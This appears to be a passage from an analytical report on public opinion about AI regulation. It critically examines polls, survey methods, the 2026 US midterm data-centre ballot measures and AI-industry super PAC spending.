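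The firm's next survey, of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026, found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The two surveys don't show a trend, since the first covered all adults and asked a different question. A voter who opposes companies building superintelligence might still accept it after proof of safety.

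Polls by organisations with less of a stake in AI policy also find majorities for caution. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, almost as many said the same about protecting workers, and about half said so about promoting innovation. People could call every goal important, so the ratings don't show what they would give up to achieve one.

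In *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, Rasmussen Reports asked 1,074 likely voters in September 2026 whether the government needs to regulate AI or should stay out of the way and let the free market decide. Sixty-four percent chose regulation and 26% chose the free market. Support for regulation was 61% in March, but the rise is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

Support is also high for some specific measures. In a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults in summer 2025, 79% favoured government certification of AI systems and 78% favoured government audits of systems already in use (RCR Wireless News, *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation*, 2025). More than 80% of Republicans and of Democrats backed certification. Support for these measures is much closer to support for AI safety regulation than general agreement that the government should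 do something about AI.

British support looks higher still. UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI* reports that in a December 2025 survey with an effective sample of 2,774 adults, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. But 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, so many people who want stronger laws doubt that the government can make them work.

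### Do worried people want more regulation?

Some British adults who aren't mainly concerned about AI also support regulating it. In the same survey, 69% were concerned about AI's future. Even if all of them wanted stronger laws, another 16% of adults must have wanted them too, or about half of the 31% who were excited or unsure.

UK Compass sorted people into six groups by their attitudes to AI. In the most enthusiastic group, 58% were excited about AI and 27% were concerned, but a large majority still supported stronger government powers. Another group, which used AI heavily and was almost evenly split between excitement and concern, strongly favoured regulation. Among ethnic minority respondents, 30% were excited about AI, compared with 17% among white British respondents. Support for strong regulation differed less, at 79% among ethnic minority respondents and 86% among white British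 respondents.

AI experts are an even clearer example. Pew found them far more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on work (73% to 23%), yet the two groups differed little on regulation. RCR Wireless News reports that 56% of the experts and about 60% of the public worried more about the US government not going far enough in regulating AI than about it going too far.

People also supported regulation before many of them were worried. In 2023 surveys by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, about 70% of Americans wanted AI regulated, while 72% worried about it little or not at all. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 86% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's July 2023 poll believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The two findings can both be true, even though the second suggests much more alarm, because people can think a disaster is possible without spending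 much time worrying about it.

David Byler, a pollster at Noble Predictive Insights, told Rowland in *Most Americans Want Government To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that most people don't work in AI and so see no downside for themselves in regulating it. Even a slight worry is then enough reason to support regulation. If he is right, support could fall when people hear about a downside that would affect them.

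#### A network of answers from Germany

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) examines the link between individuals' fear of AI and their support for regulating it. It uses phone interviews from June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, with a representative sample of 1,506 people in Germany. About 90% said there should be legal requirements for AI.

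The researchers built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is a survey answer and arrows show which answers help to predict which others. They did this in four steps:

1. A program tried different arrangements of arrows and scored each one on how well it fitted the answers, with a penalty for complexity. The researchers ruled out implausible arrows, such as one from a person's opinion of AI to their age.
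2. The program repeated the search on 2,000 random resamplings of the interviews, and the researchers combined the results into one network.
3. For every answer, they estimated its probability given the answers with arrows leading to it.
4. They then fixed one answer, such as a strong fear of losing control of AI, and calculated how the probabilities of the other answers changed.

To measure how much one answer $X_i$ matters to another answer $Y$, they used an index:

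$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The numerator is the variation in average support between people who gave different answers to $X_i$, and the denominator is the total variation in support. The index ranges from 0, where knowing $X_i$ doesn't help predict $Y$, to 1, where it predicts $Y$ perfectly.

Fear that AI will become uncontrollable scored only 0.4% for support for legal requirements, but 87.7% for views on whether the planned EU rules were too strict, appropriate or not strict enough. Among people who felt this fear most strongly, 48% said the rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected the idea that AI will become uncontrollable.

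In the network, fear is linked to support mainly through this opinion of the EU rules. Multiplying the published probabilities along that path gives about 91% support among the most fearful and 88% among the least fearful. Almost everyone wanted some legal requirements, so fear mattered mostly for how strict people wanted them to be.

The published index values look too high, though. Applying the formula to the paper's own probability tables gives the strongest predictor of support, people's opinion of the EU rules, a score of about 4.5% instead of the reported 32.9%. The published score for having recently seen media coverage of AI is also about seven times too high. The published values therefore seem to be shares of the variation that the network can predict, which is a small part of all the variation between people. Fear is very weakly related to basic support on either reading, but the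 87.7% doesn't show that fear almost determines what people think of the EU rules.

The interviews all took place at one time, so the arrows don't establish cause and effect. Only 23% of people had heard of the planned EU regulation, but 92% gave an opinion on whether it was strict enough, so many of those opinions must have been based on very little knowledge. A yes-or-no question also doesn't distinguish people who would mildly prefer a few rules from people who want many.

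#### Seven countries and a finer scale

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people online in seven countries in December 2025. They asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the average answer was 5.28. They also asked whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to society.

The regression compares people who differ in one respect while holding the other measured characteristics constant. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. The difference is real but modest, about the same as the gap between people with high and low education (0.66) or income (0.62). Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference.

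Support for regulation was lowest among people without a clear view either way, perhaps because they hadn't thought much about AI. These people, at the midpoint of the risk scale, scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw AI mainly as an opportunity. This gives outreach groups some reason to focus on people who haven't made up their minds. However, the regression can't show that making these people more worried would increase their support, because the researchers measured perceived risk but did not change it.

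### Do countries that like AI want less regulation?

India is some evidence that countries that like AI want less regulation. It was the second most excited about AI of the 32 countries in the 2026 Ipsos survey, and its average support for regulation, 4.77, was the lowest of the seven countries in Lundgren and Tallberg. But 4.77 is still above the scale's midpoint of 4, so even Indian respondents leaned towards regulation on average.

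The other six countries follow the pattern less clearly. Average support was 5.59 in China, 5.54 in Britain, 5.40 in the United States, 5.30 in Germany, 5.28 in Brazil and 5.07 in South Africa. Brazil and Germany were almost tied, although Brazilians were more excited about AI than Germans in Ipsos's polling and more concerned about it in Pew's. Seven countries are too few for a reliable correlation.

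China's first place is also doubtful. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal in the study higher than others did, which the researchers attribute to how they tend to answer surveys. Britain comes first once the regression accounts for differences in age, education, attitudes and other characteristics.

People can also want "regulation" without wanting AI safety regulation. When the researchers asked people to choose between rules to protect people from AI and rules to promote innovation, Chinese respondents showed no statistically clear preference. A Chinese citizen who strongly agrees that AI requires regulation may mean that the state should help the industry grow. Campaigners would be guessing if they counted that answer as support for testing or limits on development.

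### What inflates support

Acquiescence bias inflates support when pollsters offer only one side. Suppose that a share $a$ of people agree with everything, and that a share $t$ of everyone else favours regulation. The share who agree that AI should be regulated is

$$A = a + (1-a)\,t$$

To measure the bias, a pollster can give the opposite statement, that AI should not be regulated, to a separate random half of the sample. If everyone else has an opinion, the share who agree with that statement is

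$$B = a + (1-a)(1-t)$$

The two shares add up to $1 + a$, so the excess over 100% is the share who agree with everything. If $a$ is 15% and $t$ is 60%, then 66% will agree that AI should be regulated and 49% will agree that it shouldn't. A pollster who asked only the first question would overstate support by 6 points.

The survey for the Future of Life Institute shows signs of a similar problem. Of the approaches that Bryson Gillette asked about, heavily regulated development was the most popular, followed by regulation "like pharmaceuticals" and then regulation "like software". The last two were each more popular than an immediate pause, which just under two-thirds of adults supported, so more than a quarter of adults must have supported both kinds of regulation. Yet in the United States, a new drug needs government approval before it goes on sale, while most software needs none.

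Some answers are even harder to reconcile. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so some of them must have supported both. A person could sensibly support both drug-style and software-style rules if either would be better than the present situation, but that defence doesn't easily extend to supporting both heavy regulation and no restrictions.

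Respondents also read a description of each kind of AI before answering questions about it. For superintelligence, they read that "critics warn of extreme risks" and that many researchers thought it could arrive within months or weeks of expert-level AI. The description also mentioned enormous benefits, so it wasn't one-sided. But many respondents had probably never considered some of this information, and the survey had no comparison group that didn't read it. The results therefore show what people think after a short briefing. They might be useful for planning a campaign that would brief people this way, but they're a weaker guide to what the public already thinks.

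Some polls combine a belief about AI and a policy in a single answer option. In an April 2025 poll of 2,527 registered voters, Rowland reports, 33% chose a statement that AI threatens humanity and the government must regulate it. Another 31% said that AI isn't a threat to humanity but will eliminate many jobs and needs federal regulation. The headline figure of 64% for regulation adds the two groups together. Nearly half of these supporters rejected the danger that most concerns AI safety groups, and might be satisfied with a law about jobs.

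#### The sponsor's question

Two 2025 polls on whether US states should be free to regulate AI show how a sponsor's choice of question can shape the result. A poll commissioned by TechNet, a technology industry group, found that most voters preferred a national framework to regulation dominated by the states, according to RCR Wireless News. The other poll, published by Demand Progress, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found that 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose Republican efforts to block state AI laws (Common Dreams, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 2025).

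Both results are plausible. A voter might prefer one national law but want to keep her state's law until Congress passes one. Each sponsor got a majority it could cite to legislators, but neither result shows whether voters would give up a national law or their state's law if they had to choose.

A sponsor's views don't always shift poll results in the expected direction. The AI Policy Institute wants slower AI development, but its July 2023 poll found 56% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% against, according to Axios. Rethink Priorities found higher support for regulation the same year, at roughly 70%.

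The tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain most of the support either. When Rasmussen asked people to choose between two opposing positions, regulation led by 38 points. The British 85% also came from a choice between two options, but the alternative was voluntary industry guidelines, which are unappealing to anyone who distrusts technology companies. A harder test is whether people still want regulation when it would mean giving up something they value.

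### When the question names a cost

US pollsters mention competition with China more often than any other drawback of regulating AI. According to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 8 in 10 registered voters in December 2025 wanted careful development to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 wanted rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But the same voters disagreed about who should regulate AI. The technology industry was the most popular choice at 28%, followed by state governments at 26% and Congress at 24%. So some voters who want careful development must want companies to regulate themselves, or want no regulation at all.

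People answering the Fox question could choose caution without saying whether they would accept falling behind. Most Americans don't seem willing to fall behind. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,051 adults that September. Respondents wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States can do both only if China is slow enough or slows down too. An advocate could cite this poll in favour of an international agreement, and an opponent of regulation could cite it against the United States slowing down alone.

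Many Americans also find arguments on both sides convincing. In the University of Maryland survey, between 59% and 69% agreed with arguments against regulation, such as the danger of stifling innovation, and between 77% and 84% agreed with arguments for preventing harm before it happens. Even the lowest of these figures imply that at least 36% agreed with arguments on both sides. Opponents of a bill would therefore have many supporters they could try to win over.

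In UK Compass, a British survey, support for caution varied widely with the alternative. The survey gave people six pairs of positions, each with a case for protection and a case for openness. The protective position led in all six. Its lead was largest, at 68 points, when the alternative was to trust AI companies to manage safety voluntarily. It was smallest, at 7 points, on sharing anonymised health records with companies, where the alternative offered new treatments and 48% were opposed and 41% in favour. People seem to give up caution more readily for a benefit to patients than for a benefit to companies, although the health question also raised worries about privacy.

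#### Choosing between safety and innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg ran the most careful test, a type of survey experiment called a conjoint. Each participant saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. A computer chose these features at random. Participants picked the better proposal in each pair and rated both.

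People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 points. Because the features were randomized, this gap must come from the proposals' aim, apart from chance. The gaps for author and level were about a quarter as large.

These percentages understate the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. In those pairs, a safety proposal that faced another safety proposal won half the time by definition. If $p$ is the share of wins for safety when the aims differed, then

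$$0.43 \times 0.5 + 0.57\,p = 0.56$$

which gives $p \approx 0.61$. People chose safety over innovation about three times out of five when they had a real choice. That is a clear preference, but much weaker than polls with an unattractive alternative suggest. Inattention may account for part of the difference, since 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check and careless choices pull the result towards 50%. The preference was only slightly stronger among those who passed.

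Here, people who saw AI as a risk preferred safety over innovation much more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity. This fits the German result, in which fear was only weakly related to whether people wanted rules but more strongly related to how strict they wanted them to be.

The preference for safety was also about 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If a repeat study finds the same difference, advocates who deal only with officials and experts may be talking to people who are less inclined than the general public to put safety first.

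The table lists the main two-sided results. The middle columns give the share who took the more cautious position and the share who took the alternative.

| Poll or experiment | Cautious position | Alternative | What the alternative offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Compass: oversight | 78% | 10% | Companies manage safety voluntarily |
| UK Compass: copyright | 70% | 17% | Britain stays competitive in AI |
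| Fox News: pace | about 80% | about 20% | Staying ahead of countries like China |
| Rasmussen Reports: regulation | 64% | 26% | The free market decides |
| Lundgren and Tallberg: aim of rules | about 61% | about 39% | More innovation |
| UK Compass: health data | 48% | 41% | New treatments |

None of these questions mentions a downside of caution, such as a medical treatment arriving two years later or a factory opening in another country. Industry groups that oppose a bill would bring up such downsides, so support during a legislative fight could be lower than in any of these polls.

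People can also prefer regulation without feeling strongly about it. The clearest of the British choices was on independent oversight of AI companies, where 78% took the protective side but only 44% did so strongly. When UK Compass asked people which issues mattered most to them, 29% named the cost of living, 23% named immigration, and a low single-digit percentage named AI.

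## What US voters and lawmakers did in 2026

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 give the best evidence so far on whether Americans' wariness of AI affects how they vote. Democrats won both houses of Congress. On the same day, local voters sided against data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Polls of voters seem to contradict each other about AI. In the national exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, AI drove the vote of only 1%.

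### How 56% and 1% can both be right

The exit pollsters asked voters to rate five issues separately, while the polls with very low figures for AI asked which issue mattered most. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican firm Cygnal, gave the 1% figure at a webinar and said AI was "literally the bottom option". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a similar result from an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, in which less than 1% of the electorate considered AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

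The ratings in the table below come from Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026), which reproduces the answers of 79,668 voters. The last column uses the two results above for AI and, for the other issues, a report by the pollster J.L. Partners, covered in Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump's 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026).

| Issue | Crucial or major factor | Minor factor or none | Picked as the main issue |
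|---|---|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% | 10% | 9% at most |
| Cost of living | 89% | 11% | 33% (including the economy) |
| Iran war | 74% | 26% | 9% at most |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% | 27% | 9% at most |
| AI and data centres | 56% | 44% | 1% or less |

Wlezien's model of voting, in which each issue $j$ has a weight $b_j$, helps to explain the gap. A rating question counts the voters whose weight on an issue passes some threshold $t$. A choice question counts the voters who give that issue more weight than any other:

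$$R_j = P(b_j \ge t), \qquad C_j = P(b_j > b_k \ \text{for every other issue } k)$$

Suppose a voter puts a weight of 0.35 on the cost of living, 0.25 on corruption, 0.15 on the Iran war, 0.13 on immigration and 0.12 on AI, and calls anything above 0.10 a major factor. She will rate all five issues as major and pick the cost of living as her main one. If every voter were like her, a poll would find that 100% rate AI as a major factor and 0% pick it as their main one.

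Real voters came close to this. The shares of voters who called each of the five issues crucial or major add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five that highly. For AI the share was 56% and for the cost of living it was 89%, so at least 45% of all voters rated both highly (56 + 89 − 100). That is at least four in five of the voters who rated AI highly.

The format doesn't explain the whole gap, though. If voters who had to name one issue picked at random from those they considered crucial or major, AI would get at least 11% on this list of five, because nobody could have more than five issues to pick from. On a list of 11, it would get about 6% if voters rated the additional issues as highly as they rated the other four on average. The actual figure is 1% or less, so people who care about AI nearly always care about something else more.

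Fewer voters called AI crucial to their vote than government corruption or the cost of living. Press reports divide the 56% into 23% who called AI and data centres crucial and 33% who called them major. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reports that more than half of voters called corruption crucial, and slightly fewer said the same about the cost of living.

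AI came last among the five issues in the exit poll. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes data centres as "a top issue" for a majority of voters, but all five issues met that standard. The Cato Institute cites a Gallup poll in which AI and data centres came 10th out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026), which reports a Navigator Research poll of 3,000 midterm voters, found that the cost of living motivated them most. The other influences it highlights are healthcare, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran.

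Answers to the rating question seem to reflect a general mood about AI more than the effect of any campaign. Ohio is a rough check on this because it had more data-centre measures than any other state, and the Democratic candidate for Senate, Sherrod Brown, built his campaign around the subject. Yet 55% of voters there called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to the Cato Institute, compared with 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi.

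The 56% figure overstates how much AI influenced votes because it is easy to call something a major factor, and because the question combined AI with data centres, so it counted people angry about a nearby building site along with people worried about superintelligence. The 1% figure understates AI's influence because an issue can change a vote without being the voter's main concern. Some people who named the cost of living may also have had data centres in mind. An Ohio reporter interviewed in WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) said residents blamed data centres for electricity bills they could barely afford.

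Cygnal's own poll shows how widely support for a policy can differ from how much the issue matters to people's votes. When the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Many of the people who wanted a crackdown must have based their vote on other issues.

### The data-centre measures

Local ballot measures let people vote on data centres without ranking them against issues such as inflation. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections, counted 41 local contests about data centres on 3 November. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The one result that didn't go against data centres was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule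 requiring public hearings before the city could approve large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

Press counts of data center ballot measures differ because they cover different periods and count different things. Engadget gives 45, based on a tracking website. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia scorecard that lists at least 50 for the whole year. Voters had decided 47 of these, all but one in favour of limits. Some of those votes took place months before the midterms. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists one in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where 66% of voters chose to require voter approval for large tax-funded development districts.

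Ohio accounts for about half of the November measures. The Cato Institute counts 21 measures there, while WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) counts 18 communities. Both figures can be correct, because the city of Wilmington held four votes on rezoning land for data centres. About 80% of voters there rejected each change.

Headlines also exaggerated what passed. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) reports measures in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin. These were votes in towns, cities and counties, and no state imposed a ban. A constitutional amendment to prohibit large data centres throughout Ohio is only proposed for the 2027 ballot.

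Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio adopted outright bans on data centres with 76% and 77% of the vote, and one Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Many other measures are narrower. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* describes caps that apply only above 25 megawatts of electrical demand and pauses that last 180 days.

The 40-out-of-41 result doesn't measure national opinion, because the communities that voted weren't a random sample. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, which need organised opponents to collect signatures. Places where residents welcomed a data centre, or had never heard of one nearby, had no reason to hold a vote.

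National surveys suggest the result would still have been lopsided elsewhere. In an August poll by the news site Heatmap, 75% of the public opposed data centres in their communities. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found large majorities against local construction nationally and in every state with a close Senate race. Most Republicans were opposed too. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told the webinar that Democratic and Republican areas voted similarly on the measures.

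The measures may do less to slow AI than the vote margins suggest. Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, and WVXU expects those that already have permits or are being built to go ahead largely as planned. National Law Review says demand for computing remains strong and owners of existing data centres could charge higher rents because competitors will find it harder to build. Companies can also build elsewhere. The 25-megawatt limit in Trenton, Ohio, also doesn't require anyone to test AI systems or report accidents.

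### Water, noise and bills

The most direct evidence of how much this opposition has to do with AI safety comes from a nationally representative survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo. In the survey, 65% opposed building data centres in their communities, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. The researchers then asked people to explain their views in their own words.

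Environmental damage was the most common reason, at 28%. Fifteen percent mentioned effects on their quality of life, such as noise, and 10% mentioned higher utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry. The local and environmental reasons add up to 53%, about four times that share, although some people may have given more than one reason.

Some of the 13% gave answers close to what safety groups want. One person said AI should be "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". But not all of these answers were about AI safety, since people can distrust technology companies without worrying that their products will cause a catastrophe. The survey therefore suggests that at most about one adult in eight spontaneously connects data centres with AI safety.

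The reasons people give for opposing data centres may not fully explain their opposition. CBS News reports that voters' opinions of data centres were connected to their opinions of AI. Persily warned against dismissing complaints about bills and water as irrational, but he thought that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Telling participants that data centres also run GPS navigation and Netflix persuaded few of them. The objection was that those services already worked without building more data centres.

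A survey experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could describe the same building, with the same water and power use, to two random groups, telling one group that it is a centre for AI and the other that it is for medical records. Any extra opposition in the AI group would be due to AI. If the groups gave the same answers, water and power would be enough to explain the opposition.

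The distinction matters because companies can answer complaints about water and bills without making AI any safer. After the election, the industry group Infrastructure for America announced a voluntary pledge on transparency, community investment and avoiding extra strain on local power and water. National Law Review advises developers that projects which pay for their own power infrastructure may be in a better position. Angela Huffman, who organised against a data centre in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she doesn't oppose AI or development in general. If developers met her demands, AI safety groups couldn't count on her support for testing or audits.

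This is good evidence for Leicht's warning that people who want AI regulated may be satisfied by policies that do nothing about severe risk. It also supports part of Trippenbach and colleagues' plan, since a local, visible harm brought people to the polls, which warnings of extinction have not done. But the plan also needs anger about a nearby building to turn into support for rules on AI systems, and the November votes provide no example of that.

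### Did AI help the Democrats?

The report on the August survey suggests that the Democratic sweep and the rejection of data centres were related. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The report argues that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt them.

That lead of 23 points is much less impressive than it looks, because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres in the first place. We can work out how large the lead would be if opinions of data centres had no effect on anyone's vote. Let $s_p$ be the share of voters in party group $p$, $o_p$ the share of that group who oppose data centres, and $m_p$ the Democratic lead within the group. The Democratic lead among opponents of data centres is then

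$$L = \frac{\sum_p s_p\,o_p\,m_p}{\sum_p s_p\,o_p}$$

The national results in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) supply the shares and the leads. Democrats made up 34% of voters and backed their own party by 96 points. Republicans made up 33% and backed theirs by 87 points. The remaining 33% favoured Democrats by 17 points. Putting these figures together with the August opposition rates gives

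$$L = \frac{(0.34)(0.76)(96) + (0.33)(0.52)(-87) + (0.33)(0.67)(17)}{(0.34)(0.76) + (0.33)(0.52) + (0.33)(0.67)} \approx 21$$

The same calculation gives a Republican lead of about 12 points among people who don't oppose data centres. Opponents and everyone else would therefore differ by 33 points even if data centres hadn't changed any votes.

The comparison with the survey is approximate, because the survey came in August, covered all adults and included many people who named neither party. Among data-centre opponents who named one of the two parties, 66% chose the Democrat, compared with 61% in the calculation. Party loyalty explains most of the pattern, but may not explain all of it.

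The researchers say the link remained after they controlled for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. That is better evidence than the raw figures, but it doesn't show that data centres changed how people voted, because controlling for party doesn't rule out two other explanations. Donald Trump strongly supported building data centres, and said that people who wanted "squalor" should go without them. An independent who had turned against Trump because of inflation could therefore have become more hostile to data centres and also decided to vote Democratic. People could also have adopted the position of a candidate they already liked.

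The result also has strong rival explanations. Boak and colleagues report that about two-thirds of voters thought Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and about 8 in 10 of those voters backed the Democratic candidate. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump in its account of how Democrats won.

In a report covered by Yeni Şafak, J.L. Partners attributed 10 points of the 15-point swing towards Democrats to turnout and the other 5 to people switching sides. It found that 35% of Trump's 2024 voters stayed at home, compared with 22% of Kamala Harris's. AI could have persuaded some of the switchers or discouraged some Republicans from voting, but these figures leave limited room for a large effect through persuasion.

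Individual races are also weak evidence that campaigning against data centres won votes, because Democrats won in so many places. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won long-held Republican governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Ohio, Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won the Senate seat. But Democrats also gained Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, South Carolina and Texas, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026).

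Candidates' behaviour is slightly better evidence. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the webinar that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public pressure, though he hadn't seen their internal polling. Abbott lost anyway, and Shapiro won. Politicians seem to have believed the issue could lose them votes, and that belief can change policy even if it is wrong.

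Democrats appear to have an advantage on AI data centres. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026) reports that voters in battleground areas preferred them to Republicans on the issue by 21 points. Climate Power, an advocacy group that opposes much of Trump's energy policy, published the poll. Boak and colleagues describe the Democratic advantage on issues such as the economy as relatively slim, so data centres may be one of the party's better subjects. But voters who prefer Democrats on data centres may not know or like the party's position on testing advanced AI.

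### What the super PACs spent

Groups on both sides of the debate over AI rules also tried to influence the elections. Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI. A rival network, Public First (unrelated to the British pollster), supports transparency requirements for companies building the most advanced AI, limits on chip exports, and the right of states to pass their own laws. The newsletter HR NEWS (2026) summarises the news site The Intercept's analysis of federal spending records, with figures up to late October.

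| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Both networks, all primaries | $50.7 million |
| of which on Alex Bores's primary in New York | $21.3 million |
| Leading the Future, general election | $7.4 million |
| Public First, general election | $1.1 million |

Both networks get money from the AI industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Anthropic gave a nonprofit in the Public First network a reported $20 million on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections, and Amodei personally gave $1 million. Public First is therefore poor evidence of grassroots demand for regulation, even if its policies are popular.

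One race, for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, accounted for 42% of the primary money. Bores, a candidate and state assembly member, had written New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful AI systems to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future chose him as its first target and spent about $8.2 million against him. Public First's network spent about $13.2 million supporting him, roughly 11 times what the Future of Life Institute plans to spend on media in a year. Micah Lasher won. With 85% of votes counted, he had 39.1% and Bores had 35%.

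More of the AI money supported Bores than opposed him, which weakens the case that industry money caused his defeat. Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman, the governor and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. Some observers think the attacks helped Bores by letting him run as an opponent of the AI industry. He lost by four points in a crowded race, and that result doesn't show whether the money helped him, hurt him or made no difference.

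Leading the Future's other results were mixed. In Texas it supported the Republican Chris Gober, who won his primary in March. In South Carolina it backed the Republican senator Darline Graham, but the Democrat Annie Andrews won the seat.

After the primaries, both networks largely stopped spending. Only 5% of their direct spending went to competitive general-election races, even though Leading the Future still had $34 million. The Intercept concludes that the industry "dramatically throttled back" once it saw how the public felt about data centres and AI. If so, public opinion had an important effect, because an industry that fears drawing attention to itself is less useful to its allies. But the spending records don't establish why the networks cut back. Super PACs that want friends in Congress also have good reason to support likely winners in safe seats, and Leading the Future may have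 been saving money for later.

On the local ballot measures, the side with less money may have won easily. Mother Jones cites a claim by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in a high figure, so this one may well be too high. If industry did spend much more, the result fits Culpepper's argument that business loses some of its power when voters pay attention.

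### From support to law

Some towns made law on data centres by direct vote. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners who had approved a project for Meta, including the mayor. Conserve Ohio, the group behind the proposed state amendment, then asked state legislators for a 12-month moratorium. More local votes follow in Arkansas on 1 December and North Dakota on 15 December.

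The evidence is much weaker for laws about AI systems themselves. New York settled the RAISE Act well before the midterms, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The November results can't have caused it. General support for regulation may have made it easier for legislators to vote for the law, but Bores's campaign gives little sign that they expected it to win them votes. Bores, the candidate most closely associated with the law, lost to a colleague endorsed by Kathy Hochul, the governor who had signed it.

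As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that private bodies approved by the state certify AI systems, and AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state. The University of Maryland survey found strong support for certification by the government, but a legislator couldn't tell from it whether voters would support certification by private bodies. Details like these decide how strict a rule is in practice, but very few voters will ever follow them. A ban on data centres above 25 megawatts is much easier to understand and to campaign on.

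The main federal result of 2026 was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September, five weeks before the election. It relies on company-run safeguards, external audits and company board oversight, and creates no regulator with legal powers. Franzen cites a report by the news site Semafor that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated language that became the accord.

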